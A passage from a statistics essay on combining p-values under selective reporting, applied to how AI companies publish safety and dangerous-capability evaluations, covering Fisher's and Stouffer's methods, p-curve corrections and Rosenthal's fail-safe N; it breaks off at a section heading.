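Hiding rejections reduces the power of the combined test. Suppose a model has one dangerous capability, and a company runs five independent tests for danger. One gives a p-value of 0.0001, and the other four find nothing, each with a p-value of 0.5.

| Results published | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.0077 | 0.048 |
| The four at 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

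With all five results, both methods reject at the 5 per cent level, though Stouffer's only just does. If the company hides only the first result, neither method comes close to rejecting. With ten published tests for safety, by contrast, hiding about nine non-significant results raised the false rejection rate only to between two and three times the stated level.

Selective reporting is less effective at concealing a slight danger that appears in every evaluation than one that only one or two evaluations reveal. If each z-score has a mean of 1 instead of 0, Stouffer's method detects the danger 72 per cent of the time with five results and none hidden. If the company hides every result with a p-value at or below 0.05 and the reader has five others, that falls to about 30 per cent. But the published z-scores still average 0.56, so the evidence accumulates, and with twenty published results the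 detection rate rises to about 88 per cent.

Snyder and Zhuo (2023), in *Examining Selection Pressures in the Publication Process*, measured how often unwelcome rejections go unreported in economics. They collected nearly 30,000 "sniff tests" from 893 articles. These are checks that authors run on their own study designs, where a rejection is bad news for the author. One such check tests whether a randomised trial began with similar groups. Randomisation seldom fails, so the p-values should be nearly uniform, but Snyder and Zhuo found too few below 0.15. They estimated that the publication process had removed at least 30 per cent of the significant ones.

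*Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred* (Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues, 2019) examined the same kind of check in behavioural ecology. By chance alone, 12.5 of the 250 articles should have reported a significant difference between the groups, but only 4 did. If selective reporting explains the whole gap, significant results were published at about 0.3 times the rate of the others. Chuard and colleagues could not rule out that researchers had adjusted their data until the difference disappeared, but they thought omission more likely, partly because p-values did not pile up just above 0.05.

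In medicine, this pattern is called inverse publication bias, and *Assessment of inverse publication bias in safety outcomes* investigates it in the reported harms of drugs. If AI companies behaved like the economists or the ecologists, they would leave the result at 0.0001 unreported between 30 and 70 per cent of the time. That range rests only on an analogy, since ecologists don't have a product that depends on the outcome.

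### A non-significant result is not evidence of safety

Even when every result is published, failing to reject the null hypothesis that a model lacks a capability does not show that the hypothesis is true. *Ten simple rules for good research practice* makes the general point that a single study may be too small to detect an effect that several studies together would reveal.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide the gap can be. This randomised trial tested whether large language models help novices with laboratory work of the kind needed to build a virus. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with the models completed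 the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 5 of the 76 without (one-sided p = 0.759).

Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, so the results are imprecise. Even if the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than half the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the trial found no significant danger. It also includes 2, so a test for safety on the same data, with the null hypothesis that the models at least double completion, would not have rejected that hypothesis at the 2.5 per cent level.

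The trial's other results point weakly towards danger. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model that allowed for the same people attempting all of them, which Fisher's and Stouffer's methods cannot do. They estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In the cell-culture task, the p-value was 0.059 for all participants and 0.025 for those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. A developer who saw both analyses before choosing between them could have published only the one that suited it. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance and published both analyses.

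A test for danger on computer-based biology tasks had a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), equivalent to a z-score of about 5.8. If the two studies are independent, combining this result with the laboratory trial's by Stouffer's method gives a p-value of about 0.00015, and Fisher's method gives a smaller one. The evidence of danger comes entirely from the computer-based tasks, so a reader who saw only the laboratory trial would have a p-value of 0.759.

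A test for safety needs a limit on how much help is tolerable and a p-value calculated against that limit. Subtracting the p-value of a test for danger from 1 does not provide this. In the laboratory trial, the resulting p-value would be for the null hypothesis that the models help people or make no difference, and rejecting it would require evidence that the models hinder people.

Some regulators already require this. The European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* assumes at the start of field studies that a pesticide harms bees, so the study must show otherwise. Its stated reason is that people often read a failure to reject "no effect" as a complete lack of effects. *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?* notes that a drug company must reject the hypothesis that its drug does nothing, while a company seeking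 approval for a food must reject the hypothesis that the food has an effect. With the null reversed, a study with too little data hurts the company because it prevents approval. The company also once again gains from publishing rejections, which brings back the problem of the previous section.

### Fixing the direction in advance

Fisher's method can support opposite conclusions from the same results. Suppose two evaluations test whether the failure rate is below the limit, and their one-sided p-values are 0.001 and 0.999. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.008. Testing whether the rate is above the limit changes each p to 1 − p, which only swaps the two values, so the combined p-value is again 0.008. Both rejections can be correct, because the model may be better than the limit on one evaluation and worse on the other. But a company could publish the first test as evidence that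 the model is safe, and a critic could publish the second as evidence that it is dangerous.

Stouffer's method gives 0.5 in both directions. Replacing a p-value p with 1 − p reverses the sign of its z-score, so doing this for every p-value reverses the sign of Z and changes the combined p-value from P to 1 − P. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy group Stouffer's method with two others that also give 0.5 when one p-value is 0 and the other is 1.

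Statisticians call a method orientation-invariant if reversing the direction of every test turns the combined p-value P into 1 − P. Held, Hofmann and Pawel (2024), in *A comparison of combined p-value functions for meta-analysis*, checked five methods for this property, not including Stouffer's. Only Edgington's method, which adds the p-values, had it. If Fisher's method gives P in one direction, Pearson's method gives 1 − P in the other. *Edgington's Combination Method for Two-Study Meta-Analysis* (2026) also notes that many methods give a different answer when the direction of the alternative hypothesis is reversed.

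The difference can be large in real data. Held and colleagues combined seven trials of corticosteroids in patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Fisher's method gave a two-sided combined p-value of 0.003 when applied to one-sided p-values for lower mortality. By the mirror relation, it would have given 0.47 when applied to p-values for higher mortality. Edgington's method gave 0.18 either way.

Edgington's method is orientation-invariant, but it can miss effects that other methods detect. It missed one in these trials, for which a standard meta-analysis, which gives larger trials more weight, had a p-value of 0.0001. On the five tests for danger above, Edgington's method gives 0.23, because one tiny p-value barely changes a sum that also includes four p-values of 0.5. Fisher's method is sensitive to the smallest p-values, which makes it better at detecting an isolated danger but also makes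 its answer depend on whether the tests are for danger or for safety.

Analysts should fix the direction of the test before anyone sees the results. If the model is exactly at the limit and an analyst tests in both directions and keeps the smaller p-value, a test at the 5 per cent level falsely rejects 10 per cent of the time with Stouffer's method and almost 10 per cent of the time with Fisher's.

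The p-values in a combination must also come from tests that all test for danger or all test for safety. Suppose a report contains a test for danger with p = 0.001 and a test for safety with p = 0.01. Fisher's method combines them into a p-value of about 0.00013, but the null hypothesis is that the model lacks the dangerous capability and also fails too often. Rejecting it could mean that the model is dangerous, reliable, or both.

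The limit also needs to be set in advance, because the p-value depends on it. The model with 29 failures in 1,000 prompts has a p-value of about 0.0007 against a limit of 5 per cent, 0.04 against 4 per cent and 0.47 against 3 per cent. Levy and Perl (2026) propose in *Bounding the Black Box* that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability before a statistical tool checks the system against it. A certificate then refers to a known limit, and anyone can confirm or overturn it by repeating the test against that limit.

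### Who gains from which result

If we know which results get reported, the direction of the null hypothesis determines which error selective reporting causes. Which results get reported depends on what the publisher wants. Companies publish capability scores to impress customers and investors, and they publish results on dangerous capabilities mostly to reassure. Outside researchers who attack a model build their reputations on successful attacks.

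Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, describe two opposing pressures on reporting. Successful attacks and large effects are more likely to be published, while failed attacks and unsuccessful replications may never appear. Developers, however, can emphasise the defences they evaluated and leave out attacks nobody ran or results that are hard to disclose. They conclude that neither literature is an unbiased census, but they argue this from incentives and do not count the missing results.

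Their audit of ten models does show one gap in the public record. They found public figures on resistance to a single attack attempt for seven of the models, but figures on resistance to 100 attempts for only two. One of the two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.95 after one attempt and 0.37 after 100, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Published evaluation | Null hypothesis | Result the publisher favours | Error in the combined test |
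|---|---|---|---|
| Company's capability score | The new model is no better than the old one | Rejection | Exaggerated progress |
| Company's test for safety | The failure rate is at or above the limit | Rejection | False assurance |
| Company's test for danger | The model lacks the capability | Non-rejection | Missed danger |
| Outside attack paper | The attack does not work | Rejection | False alarm |

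Pooling company reports with attack papers does not cancel their opposite biases. Suppose a model is free of the danger being tested, outside researchers publish only results with p at or below 0.05, and the company publishes only results above it. A reader who combines three of each will reject the true global null more than 99 per cent of the time with Fisher's method and about 86 per cent with Stouffer's. The attack results have an average z-score of 2.06, while the company results average only −0.11, because removing the smallest 5 per cent of p-values barely lowers the average z-score. For the biases to cancel, the company would have to hide far more than its significant results.

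One objection to this account of incentives is that companies also gain from publicising danger. A frightening result shows that a model is powerful. It can attract attention from governments, justify releasing the model only to selected customers, or support a call for rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. If a company favours alarming results, s(p) falls as p rises in its tests for danger too, and the false rejection rates from the previous section apply to those tests, where a false rejection is a false alarm.

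The objection is right that the type of test does not settle the reporting rule. A high score on a virology benchmark, for example, can impress one reader and alarm another, so whoever publishes it faces mixed pressures. But the objection is stronger for danger in general, or for a model the company is holding back, than for a model it wants to sell next month. For a model about to be sold, rejecting the null hypothesis could mean delay or expensive safeguards, so the company has a clear reason to prefer a null result.

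A company could also respond to both incentives by publishing strong evidence of danger and clear passes while leaving out the results in between. Suppose it publishes a test for danger only when p is below 0.01 or above 0.5. Under a true null, about 2 per cent of its published p-values are below 0.01. Testing one published result at the 5 per cent level is therefore conservative, but at the 1 per cent level the false rejection rate is about twice what it should be. Withholding unfavourable results is guaranteed to keep a test for danger valid only if s(p) never falls as p rises, which cannot be inferred from a company's incentives alone.

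## Correcting the p-values when the reporting threshold is known

A reader who knows the reporting rule can undo its effect. Suppose the company publishes a result only if its p-value is at or below 0.05. A published p-value from a true null is then uniform between 0 and 0.05, so for any u between 0 and 1,

P(p/0.05 ≤ u | published) = P(p ≤ 0.05u) / P(p ≤ 0.05) = 0.05u / 0.05 = u.

Dividing by 0.05 therefore makes the p-value uniform between 0 and 1 again. The result is a conditional p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, that a published result would be at least as extreme as this one. Conditional p-values can go into Fisher's or Stouffer's method as usual.

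The correction changes the three reported p-values to 0.02, 0.2 and 0.4. Fisher's sum falls from 30.85 to 12.88, and its combined p-value rises from 0.000027 to 0.045. Under Stouffer's method, the z-scores are now 2.05, 0.84 and 0.25, and the combined p-value rises from 0.000008 to 0.035. Both methods still reject the global null at the 5 per cent level, but the evidence against it is much weaker.

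For a single published result, the corrected test rejects the null hypothesis only if p/0.05 is at most 0.05, which means p is at most 0.0025. Sood suggests squaring the significance level in this way as a rule of thumb for readers of any literature that publishes only significant results. Of the three reported results, only the first passes. The rule greatly reduces power. An evaluation with an 80 per cent chance of reaching p = 0.05 has only a 37 per cent chance of reaching 0.0025, so more than half of its published results would fail the stricter test even though the effect is real.

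### Other reporting rules

The same idea works for any known reporting rule s(p). Sood's general formula for the conditional p-value is

∫₀ᵖ s(u) du / ∫₀¹ s(u) du.

This is the probability that a published null p-value is at or below p, and it is uniform for the same reason that F(T) was uniform for a single unselected test. Under the softer rule, the company publishes every result at or below 0.05 and each of the others with probability w. The corrected value for a significant p-value is then p / (0.05 + 0.95w). The corrected values for the three reported results are as follows.

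| w | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000027 | 0.000008 |
| 0.5 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 |
| 0.2 | 0.0011 | 0.00045 |
| 0.1 | 0.0037 | 0.0018 |
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

The largest jump is in the last step. Three published results, all significant, are fairly strong evidence if the company would have published one in ten of its non-significant results, but they are barely evidence if it would have published none.

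Readers seldom know w, but they can do without it if it is the same for every non-significant result. Above the threshold, w multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels:

P(p ≤ t | published, p > 0.05) = w(t − 0.05) / 0.95w = (t − 0.05) / 0.95.

The reader can rescale the p-values separately on each side of the threshold, replacing p with p/0.05 if p ≤ 0.05 and with (p − 0.05)/0.95 otherwise. Both rescaled values are uniform under the null, whatever w is. If the company had also published a fourth result with p = 0.30, its rescaled value would be 0.26, and the combined p-value for all four would be 0.049 by Fisher's method and 0.029 by Stouffer's.

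This procedure is valid, but it treats results near the threshold strangely. A p-value of 0.049 becomes 0.98, while one of 0.051 becomes 0.001, so the slightly weaker result counts as far stronger evidence. Most readers would do better to discard the published results above the threshold and combine only the rest, which is also valid for any w.

In tests for danger, a company that hides bad news publishes only p-values above the threshold, so the correction replaces each published p with (p − 0.05)/0.95. This recovers some of the power lost to the hiding. Fisher's method combines two published p-values of 0.06 to 0.024 without the correction and to 0.0011 with it. But the correction is riskier here than leaving the p-values alone, because it produces false alarms if the company hid nothing, while uncorrected p-values are merely conservative if it hid rejections.

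### Truncated versions of Fisher's method

Statisticians were already discarding large p-values to gain power, even when they had every p-value. *TFisher Tests* (2018) describes the truncated product method, which Zaykin and colleagues introduced in 2002. It multiplies only the p-values below a chosen cut-off, because smaller ones are more likely to come from real effects.

The truncated product method uses the total number of tests as well as the p-values at or below a cut-off. Suppose the company ran 20 evaluations and only the three reported results had p-values at or below 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.05, the method gives a combined p-value of about 0.013. If the company ran 60 evaluations instead, the combined p-value is about 0.29, because 60 true nulls would produce three such results on average.

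Sood's version needs only the published results. It divides each p-value by its threshold and combines the quotients by Fisher's method. For the three reported results, the combined p-value is 0.045 whether the company ran 20 evaluations or 60. The test is valid in both cases, but it doesn't use the information in the number of hidden results. Sood's version also allows a different threshold for each result, which matters if the company's rule is not stated in terms of p-values.

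### Selective dominance

The derivation so far assumes that null p-values are exactly uniform. If the model is worse than the limit, they are conservative instead, and a conservative p-value may not remain valid after being divided by 0.05.

Dividing a published p-value by the reporting threshold does not always give a valid p-value. Suppose a test's p-value, under the null, falls between 0 and 0.01 with probability 0.01, never falls between 0.01 and 0.05, and is otherwise spread evenly above 0.05. This p-value is valid, because it is at or below any level t with probability at most t. But once the company hides everything above 0.05, every published p-value is at most 0.01, and the corrected value p/0.05 is uniform between 0 and 0.2. A reader who tests one corrected value at the 5 per cent level would reject a true null a quarter of the time.

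Sood's name for the property that rules this out is selective dominance. A p-value is selectively dominant if, under the null and for every possible reporting rule,

P(p ≤ t | published) ≤ P(U ≤ t | published) for all t,

where U is a uniform variable that goes through the same reporting rule. In words, selection must never make small p-values more common than it would if the p-values had been uniform to begin with. Ordinary validity is the special case in which the company publishes everything. Sood proves that a p-value has the property if its density under the null never falls as p rises. The imaginary test fails because its density drops to zero at 0.01.

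The correction works for most standard tests. Take a one-sided test for safety whose z-score is normal with variance 1 and mean μ, where μ is negative because the model is worse than the limit. The density of its p-value is exp(μz − μ²/2), which rises with p because z falls as p rises and μ is negative. The correction therefore holds for models worse than the limit as well as for models exactly at it. Sood shows that it also holds for permutation tests, F-tests in regression and the usual one-sided and two-sided tests. Counts from small evaluations need more care because there are gaps between the possible p-values.

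### Adding an independent replication

A conditional p-value can be combined with one that was not selected for significance. Sood does this with data from the Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists who repeated published experiments to see how many results would replicate. For each of 92 pairs of original and replication results in which the original p-value was at or below 0.05, Sood divides the original p-value by 0.05 and combines the result with the replication's unchanged p-value by Fisher's method.

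At the 5 per cent level, 47 of the 92 pairs are significant, compared with 39 of the corrected originals alone and 34 of the replications alone. Published results evidently remain informative even after a harsh correction.

Surprisingly, the corrected originals did better than the replications, and Sood does not settle on an explanation. The difference may be due to chance, to differences between the original experiments and their repeats, or to replicators wanting negative results. Selection among the originals may also have been harsher than a threshold at 0.05, in which case some of the 39 and some of the 47 are false. A significant pair also doesn't imply a successful replication, because if the original p-value is below about 0.0004, the pair is significant even if the replication's p-value is 1.

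An outside evaluator could use the same method on a company's claim. Suppose the company publishes p = 0.005, which becomes 0.1 after correction. An evaluator who had promised to publish any outcome then repeats the test and gets 0.08. Neither 0.1 nor 0.08 is significant alone, but combining them with Fisher's method gives 0.047.

### The p-curve dispute

Psychologists have been combining conditional p-values for more than a decade under the name p-curve. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons proposed the method in *P-Curve* (2014). They collected the significant results in a literature, divided each p-value by 0.05 and combined them by Fisher's method. If the test rejects the null, selective reporting alone cannot explain the results. In their example, p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04 give a Fisher statistic of 14.71 and a combined p-value of 0.022. In 2015 they switched to Stouffer's method because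 it is less sensitive to a few extreme results. A 2025 argument about p-curve is the most direct comparison of the two methods on truncated p-values.

In *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) argue that the switch was a mistake. They take three studies with z-scores of 4, 3.4 and 1.964. Stouffer's method, applied to the conditional p-values, gives a significant result of 0.048. Rounding the last z-score to 1.96 changes that result to 0.198. Fisher's method gives 0.0012 in both cases.

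Under Stouffer's method, a p-value close enough to 0.05 can cancel any amount of evidence from the other results, because rescaling turns it into a conditional p-value near 1, which has a large negative z-score. Under Fisher's method, the same p-value adds almost nothing to the sum.

The effect also appears with less finely chosen numbers. If the company had published only 0.001 and 0.01, the conditional p-values would combine to 0.020 under Stouffer's method and 0.026 under Fisher's. Adding a third result at 0.049 raises these to 0.31 and 0.086. Had the third result been 0.051, the company would have hidden it and the combined values would not have changed. A slightly smaller third p-value therefore makes the combined evidence weaker. This violates monotonicity, the one requirement that Birnbaum placed on every method of combining p-values. Both methods have this problem because both rely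 on the cut-off, but it is much worse under Stouffer's.

P-curve's current decision rule adds a second cut-off at 0.025. It runs the test once on results below 0.05 and again on those below 0.025, the "half p-curve". It finds evidence if the half p-curve gives a p-value below 0.05, or if both tests give p-values below 0.1. Morey and Davis-Stober show that the verdict can change five times as two results in a set become steadily stronger. The three reported results would fail this rule. All three are below 0.025, but dividing them by 0.025 gives 0.04, 0.4 and 0.8, which Stouffer's method combines to 0.25, above both limits.

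Their most technical objection is that Stouffer's method is inadmissible here. A test is inadmissible if another test with the same false rejection rate has at least as much power against every alternative and more against some. For two-sided z-tests, which they treat as squared z-scores, a test is admissible only if the set of results it does not reject is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. With two studies, Stouffer's method does not reject when the first is extremely strong and the second only just significant, or when the roles are reversed. Halfway between those two points, both studies are strong and the method does reject, so the set is not convex. For Fisher's method, the set is convex. A condition that Birnbaum proved in 1954 gives the same result for the one-sided z-scores of the running example.

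This is consistent with the earlier result that Stouffer's method is the most powerful test when every evaluation has the same effect, because that result assumes unselected z-scores. After truncation, the best test against equal effects still depends on the sum of the original z-scores, but Stouffer's method now sums z-scores recomputed from p/0.05.

Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, agrees that p-curve has these properties but argues that they matter little. When Simonsohn lowered every p-value by 0.001 in simulations of about ten significant studies, the combined evidence became weaker in 0.2 to 2.8 per cent of runs. Adding an eleventh study at p = 0.04988 reduced p-curve's power by 0.1 to 5 per cent, and a study with 35 per cent power has only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of producing a p-value that close to the threshold. The p-curve software also shows how the answer changes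 as the user drops the most extreme results, so the user can see whether the conclusion depends on one of them.

Simonsohn prefers Stouffer's method partly because it gives symmetric answers when the direction of the test is reversed and accepts weights, but mainly because it favors several moderately strong results over one very strong one. Five p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.03 under Stouffer's method and 0.097 under Fisher's. One p-value of 0.000001 and four of 0.045 combine to 0.68 under Stouffer's and about 0.01 under Fisher's. A single tiny p-value may come from a reporting error, a confound or fraud, so Simonsohn regards Stouffer's lower power in such cases as an advantage.

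The two sides also report different losses of power because they simulated different situations. Simonsohn found a drop of at most 2 per cent when repeating the original p-curve paper's simulations. Morey and Davis-Stober found a dramatic loss when one study had a large effect and the rest had none. Simonsohn's new simulations give all the studies in a set the same power, which suits Stouffer's method best.

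Simonsohn's main reason is somewhat persuasive for safety evaluations, because a broken grader that marks every answer as safe would produce the kind of tiny p-value that dominates Fisher's sum. But truncated Stouffer's method protects against this by giving enormous weight to how close a result lies to the threshold, which only makes sense if the reader knows exactly where the threshold is. Morey and Davis-Stober also advise against using Fisher's version for now, partly because nobody has worked out whether it is admissible for t-tests.

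In *On the poor statistical properties of the P-curve meta-analytic procedure*, a post about the dispute on the blog Statistical Modeling, the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with the critics about the statistics but values p-curve as a way to show how selection affects a literature. He would not trust a formal test based on it and would rather go back to the original, unselected data.

### If the threshold is wrong

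Suppose the company really publishes only results at or below 0.01, and a reader who assumes the usual 0.05 divides by that instead. Under a true null each "corrected" p-value is uniform between 0 and 0.2. With three results, Fisher's method at the 5 per cent level rejects when the product of the corrected values is at most 0.00184. Writing each as 0.2 times a uniform number U, this requires the product of the three U's to be at most 0.00184/0.008 = 0.23, which happens with probability

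0.23 × (1 + 1.47 + 1.47²/2) ≈ 0.82.

The reader would falsely reject the null hypothesis 82 per cent of the time while believing the correction had accounted for selective reporting. The table gives the false rejection rates for three results when the reader divides each p-value by 0.05.

| Real threshold | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.025 | 21% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 99% |
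| 0.005 | 100% | 100% |

Stouffer's method does worse because a threshold below 0.05 removes the results just under 0.05, whose large negative z-scores were holding its sum down.

If the reader assumes a threshold below the real one and discards every p-value above it, the test stays valid but loses power. For example, if the real threshold is 0.05 and the reader assumes 0.025, the remaining null p-values are uniform between 0 and 0.025. A cautious reader should therefore choose a low threshold before seeing the results.

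The next table shows what the three reported results are worth under different assumptions.

| Assumed threshold | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.00017 | 0.00006 |
| 1 (everything published) | 0.000027 | 0.000008 |

Fisher's method rejects at the 5 per cent level only if the reporting threshold is at least 0.048, and Stouffer's only if it is at least 0.044. Both therefore reject when the threshold is 0.05, but a slightly lower threshold could change either result.

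The p-values alone are not enough to determine the reporting threshold. The largest of the three is 0.02, so the threshold must be at least that high. All three could be this small because the model is safe, or because the company set its threshold at 0.02 and the model is exactly at the limit. If the threshold were 0.05 and the global null were true, all three would be 0.02 or lower about 6 per cent of the time. The correction has to assume a threshold in order to test whether the model is safe.

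The p-curve method has had this problem too. *Ambitious P-Hacking and P-Curve 4.0*, a post by the method's creators (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2016), considers p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a small enough p-value, by researchers who keep going after reaching 0.05. It finds that moderately ambitious p-hacking "fully invalidates" the original p-curve test, and it introduces the half p-curve to guard against this. It also argues that such ambition is rare, because getting from 0.05 to 0.01 takes about nine times as many analyses and researchers run out of analyses to try. However, an automated evaluation can offer a developer far more variations than a psychology experiment does.

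### Several attempts behind each result

Whether repeated attempts break the correction depends on when the company stops. Suppose it repeats an evaluation independently until one attempt gives a p-value of 0.05 or less, then publishes that attempt. If the null hypothesis is true, the published p-value is uniform between 0 and 0.05 however many attempts came before, so dividing it by 0.05 is exactly right. Replication Index's *Smart P-Hackers Have File-Drawers and Are Not Detected by Left-Skewed P-Curves* (2021) simulated studies with 11 independent outcome measures and no real effect. About 24.6 per cent of the studies produced a significant result, and the distribution of the significant p-values was flat, as the correction requires.

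Some forms of p-hacking make the correction conservative. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated a researcher who adds participants five at a time and stops once the result is significant. The resulting p-values bunch just below 0.05, so p/0.05 is too large on average. An evaluator who kept adding prompts until the result was significant would produce a similar pattern. Sood uses this bunching to argue that the squared significance level also protects readers against p-hacking.

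The argument fails if the company makes all its attempts and then reports the smallest p-value. With m independent attempts and a threshold of 0.05, the published null p-value satisfies

P(p ≤ t | published) = (1 − (1 − t)^m) / (1 − 0.95^m).

For small m this is close to t/0.05, so the error is slight. With three published results, Fisher's method on the corrected p-values rejects a true global null about 6 per cent of the time for m = 5 and 10 per cent for m = 20. For m = 100 it rejects about half the time, because the smallest of 100 null p-values is usually far below 0.05, so the threshold has little effect. A reader who knew m could use the formula as the correction. If each of the three reported results came from twenty attempts, Fisher's method would then give a combined p-value of 0.095.

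*Distributions of p-values smaller than .05 in psychology* likewise notes that picking the smallest of several p-values mainly yields very small ones and leaves no bump below 0.05. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson concluded in *Better P-curves* (2015) that psychologists very seldom select results this way. That is reassuring for psychology, where each extra analysis takes a person's time, but it is weak evidence about a developer whose software can run an evaluation under a hundred prompt formats overnight and sort the results.

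*The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) points out that p-hacking and publication bias can change the distribution of published p-values in similar ways, and that telling them apart generally requires further assumptions.

### Whether company reports have a threshold

In some fields, papers state the threshold for reporting a result. *Imputation of truncated p-values for meta-analysis methods and its genomic application* (2015) deals with studies of gene activity, many of which list only the genes whose p-values fall below a cut-off stated in advance. Readers can correct for the cut-off because they know its value and know that it applied to every gene. In psychology, journals and authors share a conventional threshold, so 0.05 is at least a reasonable guess.

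A company reporting on its own model has no such convention to follow and may never calculate a p-value. If it selects results at all, it probably does so by score, and a cut-off on the score gives a different p-value threshold for each evaluation. Suppose the limit is a 5 per cent failure rate and the company publishes only evaluations with a measured rate of 4 per cent or less. By the normal approximation, the p-value threshold is 0.32 for an evaluation with 100 prompts, 0.07 for one with 1,000 and 0.0006 for one with 5,000. A reader who divided each published p-value by 0.05 would overcorrect the smallest evaluation. Any published result from the largest would still be significant after this correction, even if the model were exactly at the limit. Sood's version of Fisher's method could handle the three thresholds, but only if the company disclosed its 4 per cent rule.

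A release policy could set a reporting threshold. Suppose a company commits to releasing a model only if it passes every safety test at the 5 per cent level, and publishes results only for the models it releases. Each report may be complete, yet every p-value in it is at or below 0.05, because a model that failed a test would have had no report. A reader who sees only these reports should therefore combine the values of p/0.05. Three passes at 0.03 would each become 0.6, which is no evidence of safety. The correction is exact if the tests are independent and the company applied the policy without exception.

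Without such a commitment, using 0.05 as the threshold is a guess based on academic journals. The reader can still calculate the combined p-value for a range of thresholds, as in the table above, but cannot tell which row applies.

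## How many unreported tests would overturn the result

A reader can calculate how many unreported tests it would take to make the combined result non-significant, instead of guessing the reporting rule. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed this calculation in 1979, in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, and the answer is now called the fail-safe N. Critics almost immediately found a flaw in the argument that a very large fail-safe N makes a finding safe because nobody could have hidden that many tests. Counting tests can still give a valid bound, but only if the reader knows how many the company ran.

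### Rosenthal's calculation

The fail-safe N starts from Stouffer's method. Suppose that besides the k published tests there are n hidden ones whose z-scores average zero. The hidden tests add nothing to the sum of the z-scores, but they raise the number of tests from k to k + n, so the combined score falls to

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √(k + n).

Setting Z equal to 1.645, the critical value at the 5 per cent level, and solving for n gives

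n = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ)² / 2.706 − k.

The z-scores of the three reported results sum to 7.47, so n is 17.6. With 17 hidden tests the combined result is still barely significant, and an eighteenth overturns it.

Under Rosenthal's rule of thumb, described in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos, 2014), a finding counts as robust if its fail-safe N is above 5k + 10. For three results the threshold is 25, so the company's results fail. Three p-values of about 0.0018 each would pass.

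The formula squares the sum of the z-scores, so doubling the number of published results at the same average strength roughly quadruples the fail-safe N. Large literatures therefore get very large values. In 1978 Rosenthal and Donald Rubin combined 345 studies of how people's expectations affect the behaviour of others, and got a fail-safe N of 65,122. They thought it unlikely that so many unpublished studies of the subject existed.

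### Why the hidden tests do not average zero

If a company publishes its significant results and hides the rest, the hidden z-scores average less than zero when the null hypothesis is true, because all the z-scores together average zero and the company has removed the highest. Scargle calculates the average z-score below the cut-off of 1.645 as −φ(1.645)/0.95, or about −0.109, where φ is the standard normal density.

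This small difference matters because each hidden test now lowers the sum as well as raising the count. For the three reported results, the condition becomes

(7.47 − 0.109n) / √(3 + n) = 1.645,

and n falls from 17.6 to about 11. Albertine (2016), in *Some Methods for Addressing Publication Bias in Statistical Meta-analysis*, makes the same correction for six studies of cash payments to poor families, and the fail-safe N drops from 1,331 to 292.

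Neither version estimates how many tests the company actually hid. If every null hypothesis is true, one test in twenty reaches p = 0.05 on average, so getting three significant results would take about 60 tests. The company would then have hidden about 57, far more than 11 or 17.

The next table extends this to larger collections. It assumes that every null hypothesis is true, that the company publishes only significant results, and that their z-scores average 2.06.

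| Published results | Tests actually hidden | Fail-safe N | Corrected fail-safe N | Rule of thumb (5k + 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 | 11 | 8 | 25 |
| 10 | 190 | 147 | 62 | 60 |
| 50 | 950 | 3,880 | 570 | 260 |

The number of hidden tests grows in proportion to the number of published results, while Rosenthal's fail-safe N grows with the square of the number published. With 50 published results, the fail-safe N is four times the number of tests actually hidden, and a reader would conclude that no company could have hidden so many. A collection made up entirely of false positives typically passes the rule of thumb once it has six results. The corrected number stays below the true number of hidden tests in every row, but with ten results it also exceeds the rule of thumb's threshold.

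In *A Generalized Publication Bias Model*, Schonemann and Scargle recount how slowly this objection reached print. The commentator Elashoff questioned the figure of 65,122 in the issue that published it. In 1980 Darlington wrote to *Psychological Bulletin* that if only the significant 5 per cent of studies had been published, 345 published studies would imply 6,900 in all. The journal rejected his paper, and later a similar one by Thomas. The point finally appeared in 1988 in Iyengar and Greenhouse's *Selection Models and the File Drawer Problem*, which argued for modelling the reporting rule instead.

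Darlington's scenario does not quite fit the 345 studies. The figure of 65,122 implies that their z-scores average about 1.22, which is below 1.645, so many of them cannot have been significant. The softer reporting rule fits better. If there were no real effect and journals had published every significant result and about 3 per cent of the others, 345 published studies would have averaged 1.22. About 3,900 more would have gone unpublished, which is a large number but far fewer than 65,000.

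The criticism had little effect on practice. Heene (2010), in *A brief history of the Fail Safe Number in Applied Research*, found 520 meta-analyses that used the fail-safe N from 1979 to 2008, with its popularity growing over that period. Heene also complains that the most cited handbooks never addressed the assumption of a zero average, although one passage he quotes calls it "artificial".

### Tolerance, not an estimate

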